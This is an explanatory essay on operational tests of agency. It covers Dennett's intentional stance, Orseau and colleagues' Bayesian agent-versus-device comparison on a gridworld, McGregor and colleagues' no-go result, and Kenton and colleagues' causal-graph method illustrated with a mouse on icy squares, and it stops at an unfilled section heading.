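# What counts as an agent: operational definitions of agency and what depends on them

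## The question, the basic terms and six test cases

In the most general sense, an agent is something with the capacity to act, and agency is that capacity in use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency* trace the earliest known use of "agent" in English to a treatise on alchemy from 1471, where it meant a force capable of acting on matter. Chemists still talk of bleaching agents. Economists apply the word to consumers and companies, lawyers to someone who acts on another's behalf, and software companies to language models that book flights or write code.

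In a very loose sense, a fire acts on a log by burning it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry places ants building a nest and a cat stalking a bird a grade above that, and things people do intentionally, such as knitting a sweater or protesting an injustice, a grade higher again. Few people would disagree about the fire or the knitter, but most of the machines people now argue about seem to fall in between. Is a thermostat doing something, or is something merely happening in it? These arguments tend to go nowhere because neither side has said what observation would change its mind.

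The question is whether there is a practical test that settles whether something, such as a bacterium, a thermostat, a company or an AI system, is an agent, and perhaps to what degree. Provisionally, an agent is a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of something. Nearly all the difficulty is in saying what "in pursuit of" means. A device, by contrast, is a system best described by a direct rule from inputs to outputs, with no mention of goals.

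### Defining a term by a procedure

The idea of defining a concept by a procedure comes from Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who produced pressures so high that every existing gauge broke down. He had to keep inventing new ways to measure pressure, so he had reason to wonder what the word meant where nobody could yet measure it. In *The logic of modern physics*, Bridgman (1927) explained the idea with a more ordinary example, length. To find the length of a house, someone lays a rod along the wall, marks where it ends, moves it to the mark and counts the repetitions. Bridgman thought length was nothing more than this procedure. He wrote that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations".

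Nobody can lay a rod out to a star, so astronomers work with angles and light instead. He concluded that, strictly speaking, the distance to a star and the distance to a goal post are different concepts that share a name. The shared name is justified because the procedures give the same number wherever both of them work.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) explains why philosophers mostly rejected the strict doctrine. If the procedure is the whole meaning of a concept, it is right by definition, and nobody can ask whether it is a good one. Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science, added that a new concept for every instrument would fragment science endlessly, when the aim is a simple and unified account. Bridgman admitted in 1938 that his remark about synonymy, taken out of context, went too far. A more modest version survived in psychology. Edward Tolman, who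 studied problem-solving in rats, treated hunger as the time since the last feeding, without denying that it is also a feeling. The philosopher Uljana Feest reads such definitions as partial and temporary statements of what scientists will count as evidence of the thing they are studying.

The modest version is the right one for agency. In this sense, an operational definition states a procedure whose outcome decides whether, or how far, the term applies. It leaves open whether the procedure captures what people cared about. Bridgman's stricter warning still partly applies, though. If two tests of agency disagree about the thermostat, neither is necessarily wrong, because they may measure different things under one name. Running both tests on the same cases is the way to find out.

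A good definition of agency must specify the data or experiments needed to apply it, such as a recording of behaviour, access to the system's insides, permission to interfere with it, or a history of how it came to be. The definition must also exclude some things, and it must apply to living and built things on the same terms. A definition that simply requires a metabolism or a microchip decides the interesting cases before anyone has examined them.

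This last requirement is harder to meet than it sounds. Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023), in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, define an agent as an information-processing system that models its environment and uses the model in its next interactions. They want a middle position between counting every interacting system as an agent and counting only conscious ones. They are neutral about what the system is made of and leave it to empirical inquiry which systems qualify. But they set a low minimum for modelling, which is any categorisation of incoming data. They allow that a system of four electrons could meet it and, in a footnote, that a single electron might in principle. The wording of the definition does not settle whether a rock that warms in the sun categorises its input, and a procedure would have to settle this.

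### Acting for reasons, and something thinner

The standard account in philosophy, by contrast, is demanding. Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies, roughly the sense in which the answer gives the person's reason for acting. She saw that this sense is hard to define, because "I was startled" also explains why someone knocked over a cup but doesn't give a reason of this kind. Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that the reason, a desire paired with a belief, must also cause the action. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Larry goes to the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. He may also want a cream soda, which the barber happens to sell. Either desire would make sense of the trip, but only the desire for a haircut caused it. For Davidson, that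 causal difference separates the reason Larry acted on from a reason he merely had.

This test is awkward even for humans. Davidson himself described a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief cause the movement, yet he has not done anything. One common repair requires the movement to be sensitive to circumstances. Someone who meant to let go, for example, would have opened his hands differently on a stickier rope. This repair matters here because an experimenter can vary the rope's stickiness and watch how the movement changes without knowing anything about beliefs.

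The standard account is clearly too demanding for simple organisms, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry points out. Nobody supposes that a bacterium reasons from premises, and Davidson thought that beliefs and desires require language, which excludes cats as well. Some philosophers argue that much human activity, from driving a familiar route to improvising jazz, also involves no inner representation of a goal. Many authors therefore look for a less demanding notion of agency that could cover bacteria and machines. Daniel Dennett attributes beliefs and desires wherever doing so predicts behaviour well (the intentional stance), while some theorists of biology tie agency to the work an organism does to keep itself in existence. A defender of the standard account can accept all this by treating intentional action as one kind of agency among several. That seems the sensible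 view, but the less demanding kind still needs a definition.

Agency in the thinner sense is also distinct from moral agency, consciousness, free will and intelligence, which people often confuse with it. A moral agent is one that others can fairly praise or blame, which excludes a cat that kills a bird. Consciousness means having any experience at all, which pursuing a goal does not obviously require. Free will concerns whether, and in what sense, a choice was up to the one who made it. Intelligence is skill at solving problems, and a tick waiting on a blade of grass can pursue a meal with very little of it.

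### Policies, causes and bits

A handful of technical terms recur in nearly every proposed test.

A **policy** is the rule, possibly random, by which a system's observations determine its actions. A thermostat's policy might be to switch the heater on below 19 degrees, switch it off above 21, and leave it alone in between. A goalkeeper who dives left on 60 percent of penalties, whatever the striker does, has a random policy.

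A **utility function** ranks outcomes by giving each one a number, and a system is supposed to pursue the outcomes with higher numbers. Suppose a traveller gives 10 to arriving on time, 4 to arriving late and 0 to not arriving. The train gets her there on time half the time and otherwise never arrives, while the bus is always late. The train is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 on average and the bus is worth 4, so she takes the train. If she gave only 7 to arriving on time, the train would be worth 3.5 and she would take the bus. We can therefore learn something about her numbers from her choices, but we can't work them out exactly, because she would make the same choices if every number were doubled or increased by the same amount.

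A **causal graph** is a drawing in which an arrow runs from each variable to the variables it directly influences. Low air pressure moves the needle of a barometer and it also brings storms, so there is an arrow from pressure to needle and another from pressure to storm, and none between needle and storm. Say that pressure is low on one day in five, that storms come on 80 percent of those days and on no others, and that the needle is never wrong. Someone who sees a low needle should expect a storm with probability 0.8. Someone who pushes the needle down with a finger has learned nothing about the weather and should stay at the overall rate, 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. In the usual notation:

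P(storm | needle low) = 0.8, but P(storm | do(needle low)) = 0.16.

An **intervention** is a change made from outside to a variable, or to the way it depends on other variables, in order to see what else changes. Pushing a gauge's needle is an intervention, whereas reading it is observation. An electrician who rewires a thermostat so that its "on" signal starts a cooler has intervened on a dependence between variables rather than on the value of one.

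The difference between observing a system and intervening on it matters a great deal for anything that might be an agent, because observation misleads most about systems that control things well. In a house with a good thermostat, the furnace burns harder on cold days and the indoor temperature hardly changes. A long table of readings would show almost no relation between the two. Shutting the furnace off for an evening would quickly show that it heats the house.

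**Entropy** measures uncertainty in bits. For a variable X whose values x have probabilities p(x),

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47, and a coin with two heads has none. **Mutual information** is how many bits knowing one variable tells you about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows Y. Imagine food that lies to an animal's left or right with equal odds, and a nose that gets the side right nine times in ten. The animal starts with 1 bit of uncertainty and has 0.47 left after a sniff, so the nose supplies about 0.53 bits. A nose that is right half the time supplies nothing. The quantity is the same in both directions and is blind to causes. The barometer needle and the storm share plenty of information although neither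 moves the other, and so anyone who wants to measure a system's influence in bits has to bring in interventions as well.

### Six cases

The following systems are test cases for any proposed definition. They differ in material, origin and how readily people describe them as having goals.

A **rock** has rolled into a drainage pipe and blocked it, flooding the field behind. The rock has a large effect on its surroundings, it stays in place against the push of the water, and anyone can write down a utility function that it maximises, with 1 for staying put and 0 for moving. The case is hard mainly for people who write definitions, because they need a reason to treat the rock differently from the other five cases beyond the fact that it is a rock.

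The **thermostat** follows the policy given above, with the room's temperature as its only observation and the heater switch as its only action. In ordinary use, the description "it is trying to keep the room at about 20 degrees" predicts the same behaviour as the short rule about 19 and 21 degrees, so it is hard to see what could favour one over the other.

Another test case is a **bacterium** swimming up a sugar gradient. *Escherichia coli* swims straight for a moment, tumbles into a random new direction and swims again. It compares the current sugar concentration with the concentration a few seconds ago and tumbles less often when the concentration is rising, so on average it drifts towards the sugar. This rule is barely more complex than a thermostat's, but a bacterium that follows it badly may starve, and it is not obvious whether a test of agency should take that into account.

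The **go-playing network** learned by playing many games against itself, while the training procedure adjusted its numerical parameters to favour moves that led to wins. The engineers then froze the parameters, so the network now always gives the same probabilities for the legal moves in a given board position. It seems to be pursuing victory, but wins and losses no longer change it. The pursuit may therefore belong to the finished network, to the training that shaped it, or to both.

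A **language model acting through tools** drives much of the current interest in agency. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, contrasts a bare model, which maps a prompt to a response and retains nothing, with the same model inside a loop that lets it call software tools, read the results, store memories and try again. Foster reserves the word "agent" for the loop, and distinguishes systems that generate their course of action from a goal at runtime from systems that carry out a policy people fixed beforehand. Automated trading systems and autonomous spacecraft belong to the second group. Foster also grants that the model inside the loop is a fixed function while it runs, which makes the distinction somewhat less clear. It is hard to decide which parts of such a system to test for agency, because the goal arrives in a user's message, the skill lies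 in the model's frozen parameters, and the memory and tools are outside those parameters.

The last case is a **firm**, which tracks its costs, its sales and its rivals' prices, and sets its own prices, apparently to make a profit. It is made up of people with their own goals, and possibly none of them aims at the firm's profit. Philosophers disagree about whether a group can have beliefs and intentions beyond those of its members. Barzegar and colleagues face the same puzzle with ants, and count both the ant and the anthill as agents, depending on the scale of observation.

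## Agency as the better explanation of behaviour

One test for the thinner kind of agency is how well talk of goals predicts what a system does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who defended this idea for decades, described three strategies for predicting things in *True Believers* (1981). Someone who takes the physical stance predicts from a thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics, as a cook roughly does when she predicts what will happen to a pot on a hot burner. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the material and assumes that the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains springs or chips.

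A predictor who takes the **intentional stance** treats the thing as a rational agent. The predictor works out what it ought to believe, given where it is and what it has had a chance to learn, and then what it ought to want. The prediction is that it will do whatever serves those wants, given those beliefs.

The strategy is powerful because it skips a lot of detail. In one of Dennett's examples, a man tells his wife on the telephone that he will be home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. Anyone listening can predict that a car will soon stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. A Martian with perfect knowledge of physics could predict the same thing from the positions of particles, but would have to calculate the whole journey, including how the car slows down at a junction and avoids a collision.

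Dennett holds that a system is a believer in the fullest sense if the intentional stance yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour. People can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it works is an objective matter.

This seems to count far too many things as agents. Dennett gave the example of the lectern he was speaking from. We could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, which correctly predicts that it will not move. The rock in the drainpipe qualifies in the same way. Dennett replied that the stance doesn't help us predict anything here, because we already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. With a chess computer, by contrast, the stance is often the only practical way to predict what it will do. It narrows a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen reasonable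 ones.

How practical the intentional stance is depends on who is using it. A good engineer doesn't need it for a thermostat, and the Martian wouldn't need it for us. But Dennett points out that when a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, countless other finger movements and vibrations of the vocal cords would have had the same effect on the market. He argues that a Martian who predicted the actual movements perfectly but never noticed this would have overlooked a real pattern.

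### When a pattern is real

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) defined a pattern as existing in some data if there is a description of the data that takes fewer bits than listing it item by item, whether or not anyone ever finds that description. For example, listing a picture of 900 dots, each black or white, takes 900 bits. If the dots alternate in blocks of ten black and ten white, a short rule describes them. If nine dots break the rule, we can state the rule and then name the exceptions at about 10 bits each, which still takes far fewer than 900 bits. If half the dots are noise, no description is shorter than the list.

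Dennett accepted that two such patterns can be present in the same data. He imagined Brown and Jones, who each predict the behaviour of a woman called Ella from their own account of what she believes and wants. Both predict well over the years, but they make different mistakes, which each attributes to noise. Their accounts can differ on something as serious as whether Ella will kill herself. Dennett thought there might be no deeper fact that determines which account gives her real beliefs.

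Engel (1995), in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, objected that the notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate for Dennett's purposes. It is too weak to serve as a test of agency on its own, because striped pictures and falling stones contain real patterns but have no goals. For something to count as an agent, a description of it in terms of goals has to do better than the best description without them, not just better than a list of the raw data.

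### A probability of being an agent

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned this comparison into a calculation. They consider a system that receives an observation x and returns an output y at each time step. An observer who has recorded both series compares two families of explanation.

The first family contains devices. Each device d is a rule that gives the probability of the next output from what has happened so far, and it has a prior weight w_d. The weighted average of all these rules, called a mixture, gives the recorded outputs the probability

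M_d(y | x) = Σ_d w_d · d(y | x).

The second family contains agents. Each one has a utility function u with a prior weight w_u, and a policy π_u that usually takes the best available action for u and sometimes slips. Their mixture gives the same outputs the probability

M_g(y | x) = Σ_u w_u · π_u(y | x).

The observer starts with even odds between the two families. Bayes' rule then gives

P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / (M_d(y | x) + M_g(y | x)).

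If the record has a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the goals and 1 in 50,000 under the rules, and both have equal prior weight, the system is an agent with probability 0.98. Orseau and colleagues call this probability subjective because it depends on the observer's prior weights and background knowledge.

They tried the method on a yellow triangle that moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Considered as a device, the triangle reacts only to the kind of cell in front of it and to its own last move. With six kinds of cell and four possible last moves, there are 24 situations and 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, possible fixed rules. The device mixture in effect learns the rule as it goes along. It gives each move a probability of 1/4 when the triangle first meets a situation. If the triangle keeps making the same move in that situation, the probability of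 that move rises to 2/5 the second time and 1/2 the third, so repeated behaviour soon becomes probable under the device mixture.

If the triangle is an agent, it wants to reach one of the four balloons and knows the map. Its error rate ε is unknown, so the calculation averages over all values from 0 to 1. Suppose the triangle makes 30 moves in a row, each the only best move towards the red balloon. An agent heading for red would do this with probability (1 − ε)³⁰, which averages to 1/31. Red is one of four possible goals, so the run has a probability of at least 1/4 × 1/31 = 1/124. Random guesses would match all 30 moves about once in 10¹⁸ attempts.

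The results are negative log likelihoods, −ln P, so a lower number means a better explanation. A difference of k between the two numbers corresponds to odds of eᵏ to 1.

| What the triangle does | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | device, about 300 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent, about 940 to 1 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent, about 98,000 to 1 |
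| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | device, about 100 billion to 1 |
| Heads for one balloon, then goes to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | agent, about 700 trillion to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | device, about 12 to 1 |

Most of these results match intuition. For example, the balloons explain the circling slightly worse than random guessing, which would give a loss of 25 × ln 4 = 34.7 over 25 moves. Surprisingly, the clumsy route to a balloon is much stronger evidence of agency than the direct one. Orseau and colleagues explain that the balloon in the detour is hard to reach, which makes up for the wasted steps. The direct trip is only modest evidence because a simple reaction rule can easily imitate it.

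The triangle that switches goals is classified as an agent only because the agent mixture allows goals to change. Orseau and colleagues let the goal switch at step t with probability 1/(t + 1), because people often switch goals halfway. Without this allowance, the agent explanation scores 92.14, where lower is better, and the device explanation is favoured by about a trillion to 1. A single assumption about what agents are like can therefore reverse a verdict that looks overwhelming.

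The wall-follower is a similar case. The triangle seems to want to avoid walls, though Orseau and colleagues plausibly suggest that this impression fades once we see how simple its reaction rule is. However, avoiding walls was not among the four goals tested, so the figure of 45.55 reflects how poorly looking for a balloon explains the triangle's movements. Adding it as a fifth goal would presumably have narrowed the gap between the agent and device explanations. The agent explanation also has an advantage, because its planner uses the whole map while the device reacts to one cell.

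The random walk shows that the final probability can mislead. Modelling each of the 100 steps as a roll of a fair four-sided die gives a negative log-likelihood of 100 × ln 4 = 138.6, and both explanations fit the walk slightly worse than that. The formula still gives a 92 percent probability that the triangle is a device, because it divides all the probability between two families. It therefore helps to check the likelihoods as well as the final probability.

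### A utility function for everything

An old objection applies to every definition that ties agency to goals. Whatever a system does, someone can write down a utility function that gives 1 to doing exactly that and 0 to doing anything else, and the system then maximises it perfectly. Saying that a system behaves as if it maximised a utility function therefore rules out nothing. We can attribute to the lectern a wish to stay where it is in this way, and we can choose numbers that make the rock in the drainpipe a success.

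The best reply is that such a utility function is too long. In the general version of their method, Orseau and colleagues give each device a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length in bits of its description in a chosen programming language, and they weight utility functions in a similar way. In the gridworld, picking one fixed reaction rule out of 4²⁴ takes 48 bits. A utility function that rewards the triangle for following that rule has to contain the rule, so it takes those 48 bits plus a few more to specify the reward, and it can never predict the triangle's moves better than the rule does. The goal "reach the red balloon" takes only 2 bits, because there are four balloons, and it predicts moves across the whole grid.

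Comparing mechanical and goal-based descriptions gives sensible results for three examples that Orseau and colleagues borrow from Dennett. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain the shape of its path, whereas Newton's laws do. The thermostat is a borderline case, because its switching rule and its apparent goal are about equally simple to state. The third example is a game-playing computer, for which they use AlphaGo, DeepMind's go program. Its policy network plays well even without searching through future moves, and used this way it is purely reactive. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at go" is very short.

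Of the other test cases, the rock counts as a device, or at best the two explanations tie, since "it wants to stay" is no shorter than "it stays". The bacterium is probably close to the thermostat, because its rule for swimming and tumbling is short, and the goal of reaching sugar predicts its drift but not its individual tumbles. For the language model with tools, someone who knows that a user has asked for a cheap flight can predict that the system will look up fares, though not which words it will produce, and the alternative explanation requires writing out the model's parameters. A firm's pursuit of profit is also a short description that covers many price changes. The language model and the firm probably both count as agents on this test, but nobody can be certain without specifying the rival explanations in detail.

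The general version also has a difficulty, which Orseau and colleagues point out. If the device family includes every possible program, some of those programs contain a planner. Such a program takes in a goal, works out the best move and makes it, but it still counts as a device because it is formally a rule from inputs to outputs. If the planner takes 10,000 bits to write, then describing an agent as a device never takes more than about 10,000 extra bits, however long anyone watches it. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs for running time, which would count against devices that plan. But the agent family's planning would carry no such penalty, so almost everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they propose penalising utility functions more heavily, for instance by doubling ℓ in the exponent. These repairs are reasonable, but they are also choices, and whether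 a case as close as the thermostat counts as an agent will depend on them.

### Many readings of one system

So far the observer has known what world the triangle is in. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) removed this assumption in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* and looked at every combination of goals and beliefs that fits a system's behaviour. The proofs are in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025).

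Their theorist knows the system's whole policy, for any series of inputs and over any number of trials, rather than just one recording of its behaviour. To read the system as an agent, she imagines a world that takes in the system's actions and sends back sensor readings, along with a success signal that the system cannot see. This imagined world represents the system's goal and its beliefs about its surroundings. The reading is permissible if no other policy would give a higher probability of at least one success in that world.

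A reading should also stay consistent over time. If the system has certain beliefs now, then after one more observation it should behave as if it had updated them. McGregor and colleagues show that, for a system with no limits on its memory or reasoning, every permissible reading can be updated in this way. The update follows Bayes' rule, with the added assumption that the system has not yet succeeded. Suppose the system's first move succeeds nine times in ten, it can't tell whether it has succeeded, and a second success is worth nothing. It should then choose its next move entirely for the one case in ten in which the first move failed.

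Real systems have limits that can make the update break down. The standard example is an absent-minded driver who must take the second exit but can't remember whether he has passed the first. If he always turns off, he leaves too early, and if he never does, he misses both exits. In this simple form of the puzzle, the best he can do is toss a coin at each exit, which succeeds one time in four. After passing the first exit, a driver who updated properly would be certain to take the second, but this driver tosses a coin again. His policy is the best available to someone without memory, but no series of properly updated beliefs fits it.

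Even a consistent reading is rarely the only one, because a change in the beliefs we attribute to a system can make up for a change in the goals. We can read the thermostat as believing that the room is at 18 degrees and wanting it warmer, or as believing that a water tank is too low and wanting it fuller, since its policy would be the same if an engineer wired it to a tank. Dennett made this point in 1981. He thought that the alternatives would become fewer as a system gained more senses and more ways to act, until only one was left in practice, though never in principle. McGregor and colleagues count all the alternatives as permissible, including those in which the system is badly wrong about where it is. They regard this as a strength, because it lets us choose both whether to take the intentional stance and how to apply it.

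Some of the readings are empty, because any behaviour is optimal for a system that believes nothing it does affects its success. McGregor and colleagues therefore also consider a stricter condition, that the system's policy should be the only optimal one for some imagined world. Only deterministic policies meet this condition, and all of them do. A random policy can't be the only optimal one, because if it is optimal, the fixed policies it mixes must be equally good. If diving left and diving right are equally promising for a goalkeeper who alternates at random, he could do just as well by always diving left. For any deterministic policy, there is a world in which any departure from it makes success impossible. A belief in that world is made to measure for the policy, just as a utility function can be.

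So agents in this sense have no distinctive behaviour for a test to find. McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and present it as a challenge to Orseau and colleagues' approach. In the companion paper, McGregor and colleagues question whether anyone can distinguish agents from non-agents in this way even in principle. More data would not help, because the theorist already knows everything the system would ever do.

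But the theorem doesn't refute the comparison of description lengths. Orseau and colleagues accept that every physical system can be described as an agent or as a device, and they compare the lengths of the two descriptions. McGregor and colleagues have no such measure. They acknowledge that their framework can't determine which readings are better or more natural, and they doubt it would often be useful to suppose that a system believes it must do exactly what it does. The theorem does show that only the prior weights separate agents from devices, so anyone who rejects the weights has no test left.

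### What people call an agent

People attributed goals to moving shapes long before anyone used prior weights to describe that inference. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film in which two triangles and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens and closes. Nearly all the viewers described the film as a story about characters, and many saw the large triangle as a bully, although Heider and Simmel had planned every movement.

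The viewers' description, "The big one is chasing the small one", is much shorter than a list of positions, and it helps to predict what comes next. It is wrong only about where the chase came from. The gridworld test cannot identify the source of the movement either, because it uses only the triangle's path, even if the experimenter dictated every move in the simulator. Some critics therefore complain that a test based on compression counts accidental optimisers as agents.

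Chatbot users disagree about whether they are talking to an agent, whereas viewers of the film mostly agree with one another. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, cite a 2024 study by Anicker and Flaßhoff in which people filled in a questionnaire after talking to a chatbot based on a language model, and only some of them saw it as an agent. They conclude from this and from work in sociology and anthropology that agency is a status people grant one another, and sometimes machines, in particular social situations, rather than a property inside a system. They point out that some languages, such as Samoan, can give grammatical clues to whom a speaker regards as an agent, and they cite the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who holds that agency is not a quantity anyone can measure.

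It is worth studying when people start to treat a machine as an agent, but their disagreement about whether it is one doesn't show that the question has no right answer. Dennett's criterion depends on how well people's opinions of a chatbot predict its next reply, which a questionnaire recording those opinions doesn't measure. An experimenter could test this by asking users who saw the chatbot as an agent, and users who didn't, to forecast what it will do in an unfamiliar situation. If the first group did no better, treating the chatbot as an agent would not have improved their predictions, just as nobody predicts a lectern's behaviour better by supposing that it loves the centre of the civilised world.

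## Agency as adapting when consequences change

A record of behaviour can't show whether a system is good at something by accident. A rock stuck in a field's drainpipe holds back the water as well as a purpose-made plug would, so however long we watch, we can't tell whether someone is keeping the field flooded on purpose. We can find out by widening the pipe. Someone who wanted the field to stay flooded would fetch a bigger plug, whereas the rock would let the water past.

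*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world in a different way. A firm qualifies because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The definition draws partly on Dennett's idea that agents are moved by reasons, but it tests for agency by experiment instead of relying on an observer's judgement about which description works best.

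The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published a later version in 2023. Its abstract, reprinted as Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2024), *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, is slightly more cautious than the original. It offers a way to discover agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions", and both qualifications are important.

### A mouse on ice

The main example in *Discovering Agents* is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy. With probability p = 0.75 it ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the opposite side. Cheese lies on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

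A mouse that heads right can succeed in two ways. It can keep its footing and find the cheese on the right, or it can slip and find the cheese on the left. The expected utilities are therefore

right: pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

left: (1 − p)q + p(1 − q) = 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3.

Now an experimenter moves the cheese, so that q = 0.1. The same formulas give 0.3 for right and 0.7 for left, so a mouse that wants cheese should change direction. It should also change direction if the cheese stays put but the ice becomes slippery enough that p = 0.25. The mouse would then usually slide opposite to the direction it chose, so it does best by heading away from the cheese. In general, right beats left by (2p − 1)(2q − 1), so making both changes restores the original best choice.

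| Mouse goes where it chose (p) | Cheese on the right (q) | Value of right | Value of left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | right |

A clockwork mouse that always turns right looks as clever as a real one in the top row, and only the middle rows show the difference. Comparing description lengths would not tell the two apart, because the policy "go right" takes a single bit to state and "it wants the cheese" can't be any shorter. Kenton and colleagues raise this objection to Orseau and colleagues' method, and also object that the method may classify the rock as an agent.

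The mouse must be able to learn about the change. Kenton and colleagues imagine putting it in the same three squares repeatedly, where it can learn only from earlier rounds. A lasting change to the ice or the cheese is then a mechanism intervention, because the mouse can adapt to it. Moving the cheese in a single round, after the mouse has formed a habit, is an ordinary intervention on a single value, and a mouse that goes the wrong way in that round has not failed the test. The experimenter has to make the change permanent and record the mouse's policy only after it has stopped learning. Recording the policy exactly would take infinitely many rounds.

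### Arrows between rules

The causal graph of a single round is simple. The mouse's choice D influences its position X, and its position influences its utility U. Kenton and colleagues add a second variable for each of these, written with a tilde, which stands for the rule that produces it. X̃ is the slipperiness of the ice (the value of p), Ũ is the rule for placing the cheese (the value of q), and D̃ is the mouse's policy. Each of them has an arrow to the variable it governs. They call the result a mechanised causal graph, and the interesting arrows in it are the ones between rules:

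D → X → U

X̃ → D̃ ← Ũ

Changing the ice or the cheese changes the mouse's policy, so there are arrows from X̃ and Ũ to D̃. These arrows run against the direction of cause and effect within a round, because the rule for placing the cheese affects the mouse's rule for choosing even though the cheese comes after the choice. This is possible because the mouse learned about the cheese in earlier rounds. Such arrows are rare in the inanimate world. For example, air gets colder with altitude in the same way in Nepal and in the Netherlands, and raising a mountain range would not change how temperature depends on altitude. Many machine learning methods assume that all rules are independent of one another in this way, but Kenton and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when agents help to produce the data.

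The arrows so far don't distinguish what the mouse wants from what helps it get that. Its policy responds to changes in the ice as well as the cheese, though presumably it cares where it ends up only because that affects how much cheese it gets. The experimenter can test this by breaking the link between position and cheese, for instance by giving out cheese at the same rate wherever the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it valued its position only as a means. She can't run this test on utility, because utility has no downstream effects to cut off.

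Kenton and colleagues call an arrow from one rule, W̃, to another, Ṽ, a **terminal edge** if it passes two checks. First, Ṽ must still respond to W̃ when the experimenter cuts W off from everything W directly influences, which shows that W matters for its own sake. Second, Ṽ must stop responding to W̃ when she cuts V off from everything V directly influences, which shows that V was responding because of its consequences. Suppose she cools the floor to make it slicker, and the cold stiffens the clockwork mouse's spring so that the mouse veers left. The mouse's rule has changed along with the ice, but it would have veered left even if its movements had no effects, so this arrow fails the second check and is not a terminal edge.

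### From experiments to a picture of agents

Two algorithms implement these ideas. One draws the graph by testing each ordered pair of variables. It holds all the other variables fixed, changes the first of the pair and checks whether the second responds. The mouse example has six variables, so there are 30 ordered pairs, seven of which get an arrow. The algorithm then runs the two cutting checks on every arrow between rules and marks the terminal edges.

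The other algorithm identifies the agents from the marked graph. For each terminal edge from W̃ to Ṽ, it labels V a decision and W a utility. It assigns decisions and utilities connected by a chain of terminal edges to the same agent, and leaves everything else unlabelled. For the mouse, the only terminal edge runs from Ũ to D̃, so D is a decision, U is the utility it serves and X is neither. The algorithm finds this without being given the information that there is a mouse or that it likes cheese. If no rule responds to any other, the algorithm finds no agents and returns an ordinary causal graph.

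Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure gives the right answer under five assumptions:

1. Causal paths from an agent's decisions to its own utilities connect them all into one group, and no two agents share a utility.
2. Whatever the experimenter changes, every agent takes the change into account and chooses the best policy it can, given what the other agents do.
3. An agent that finds several policies equally good always chooses between them in the same order, so it never switches without a reason.
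4. Only decisions have terminal edges pointing into their rules.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way she likes.

If a system satisfies all five, the two algorithms recover its true structure, including which variables are decisions, which are utilities and which agent each belongs to. In the main step of the proof, the experimenter sets up a game in which an agent gets 1 for choosing "yes" and 0 for choosing "no", and the agent chooses "yes". When she reverses the payoffs, it chooses "no", which shows that its policy responds to its utility. When she then disconnects the choice from its effects, all policies are equally good, so reversing the payoffs changes nothing and the edge counts as terminal.

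This result is weaker than it may sound. It applies to ideal decision-makers, and a real mouse is forgetful and sometimes frightened. The theorem excludes false alarms mainly because its fourth assumption is that only decisions behave like decisions. Without the full set of assumptions, Kenton and colleagues claim only that the procedure will find a decision if the model includes something the agent cares about enough, and if the experimenter can change it so that the best policy changes and the agent has a chance to respond. The procedure may then also mislabel some other things as decisions.

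A negative result is also hard to interpret. If the experimenter lowers q from 0.9 to 0.6, heading right is still worth 0.55 and heading left 0.45, so even a perfect mouse would keep heading right. Someone who tried only this change would conclude that the mouse doesn't adapt, even if it does.

### Merged and missing agents

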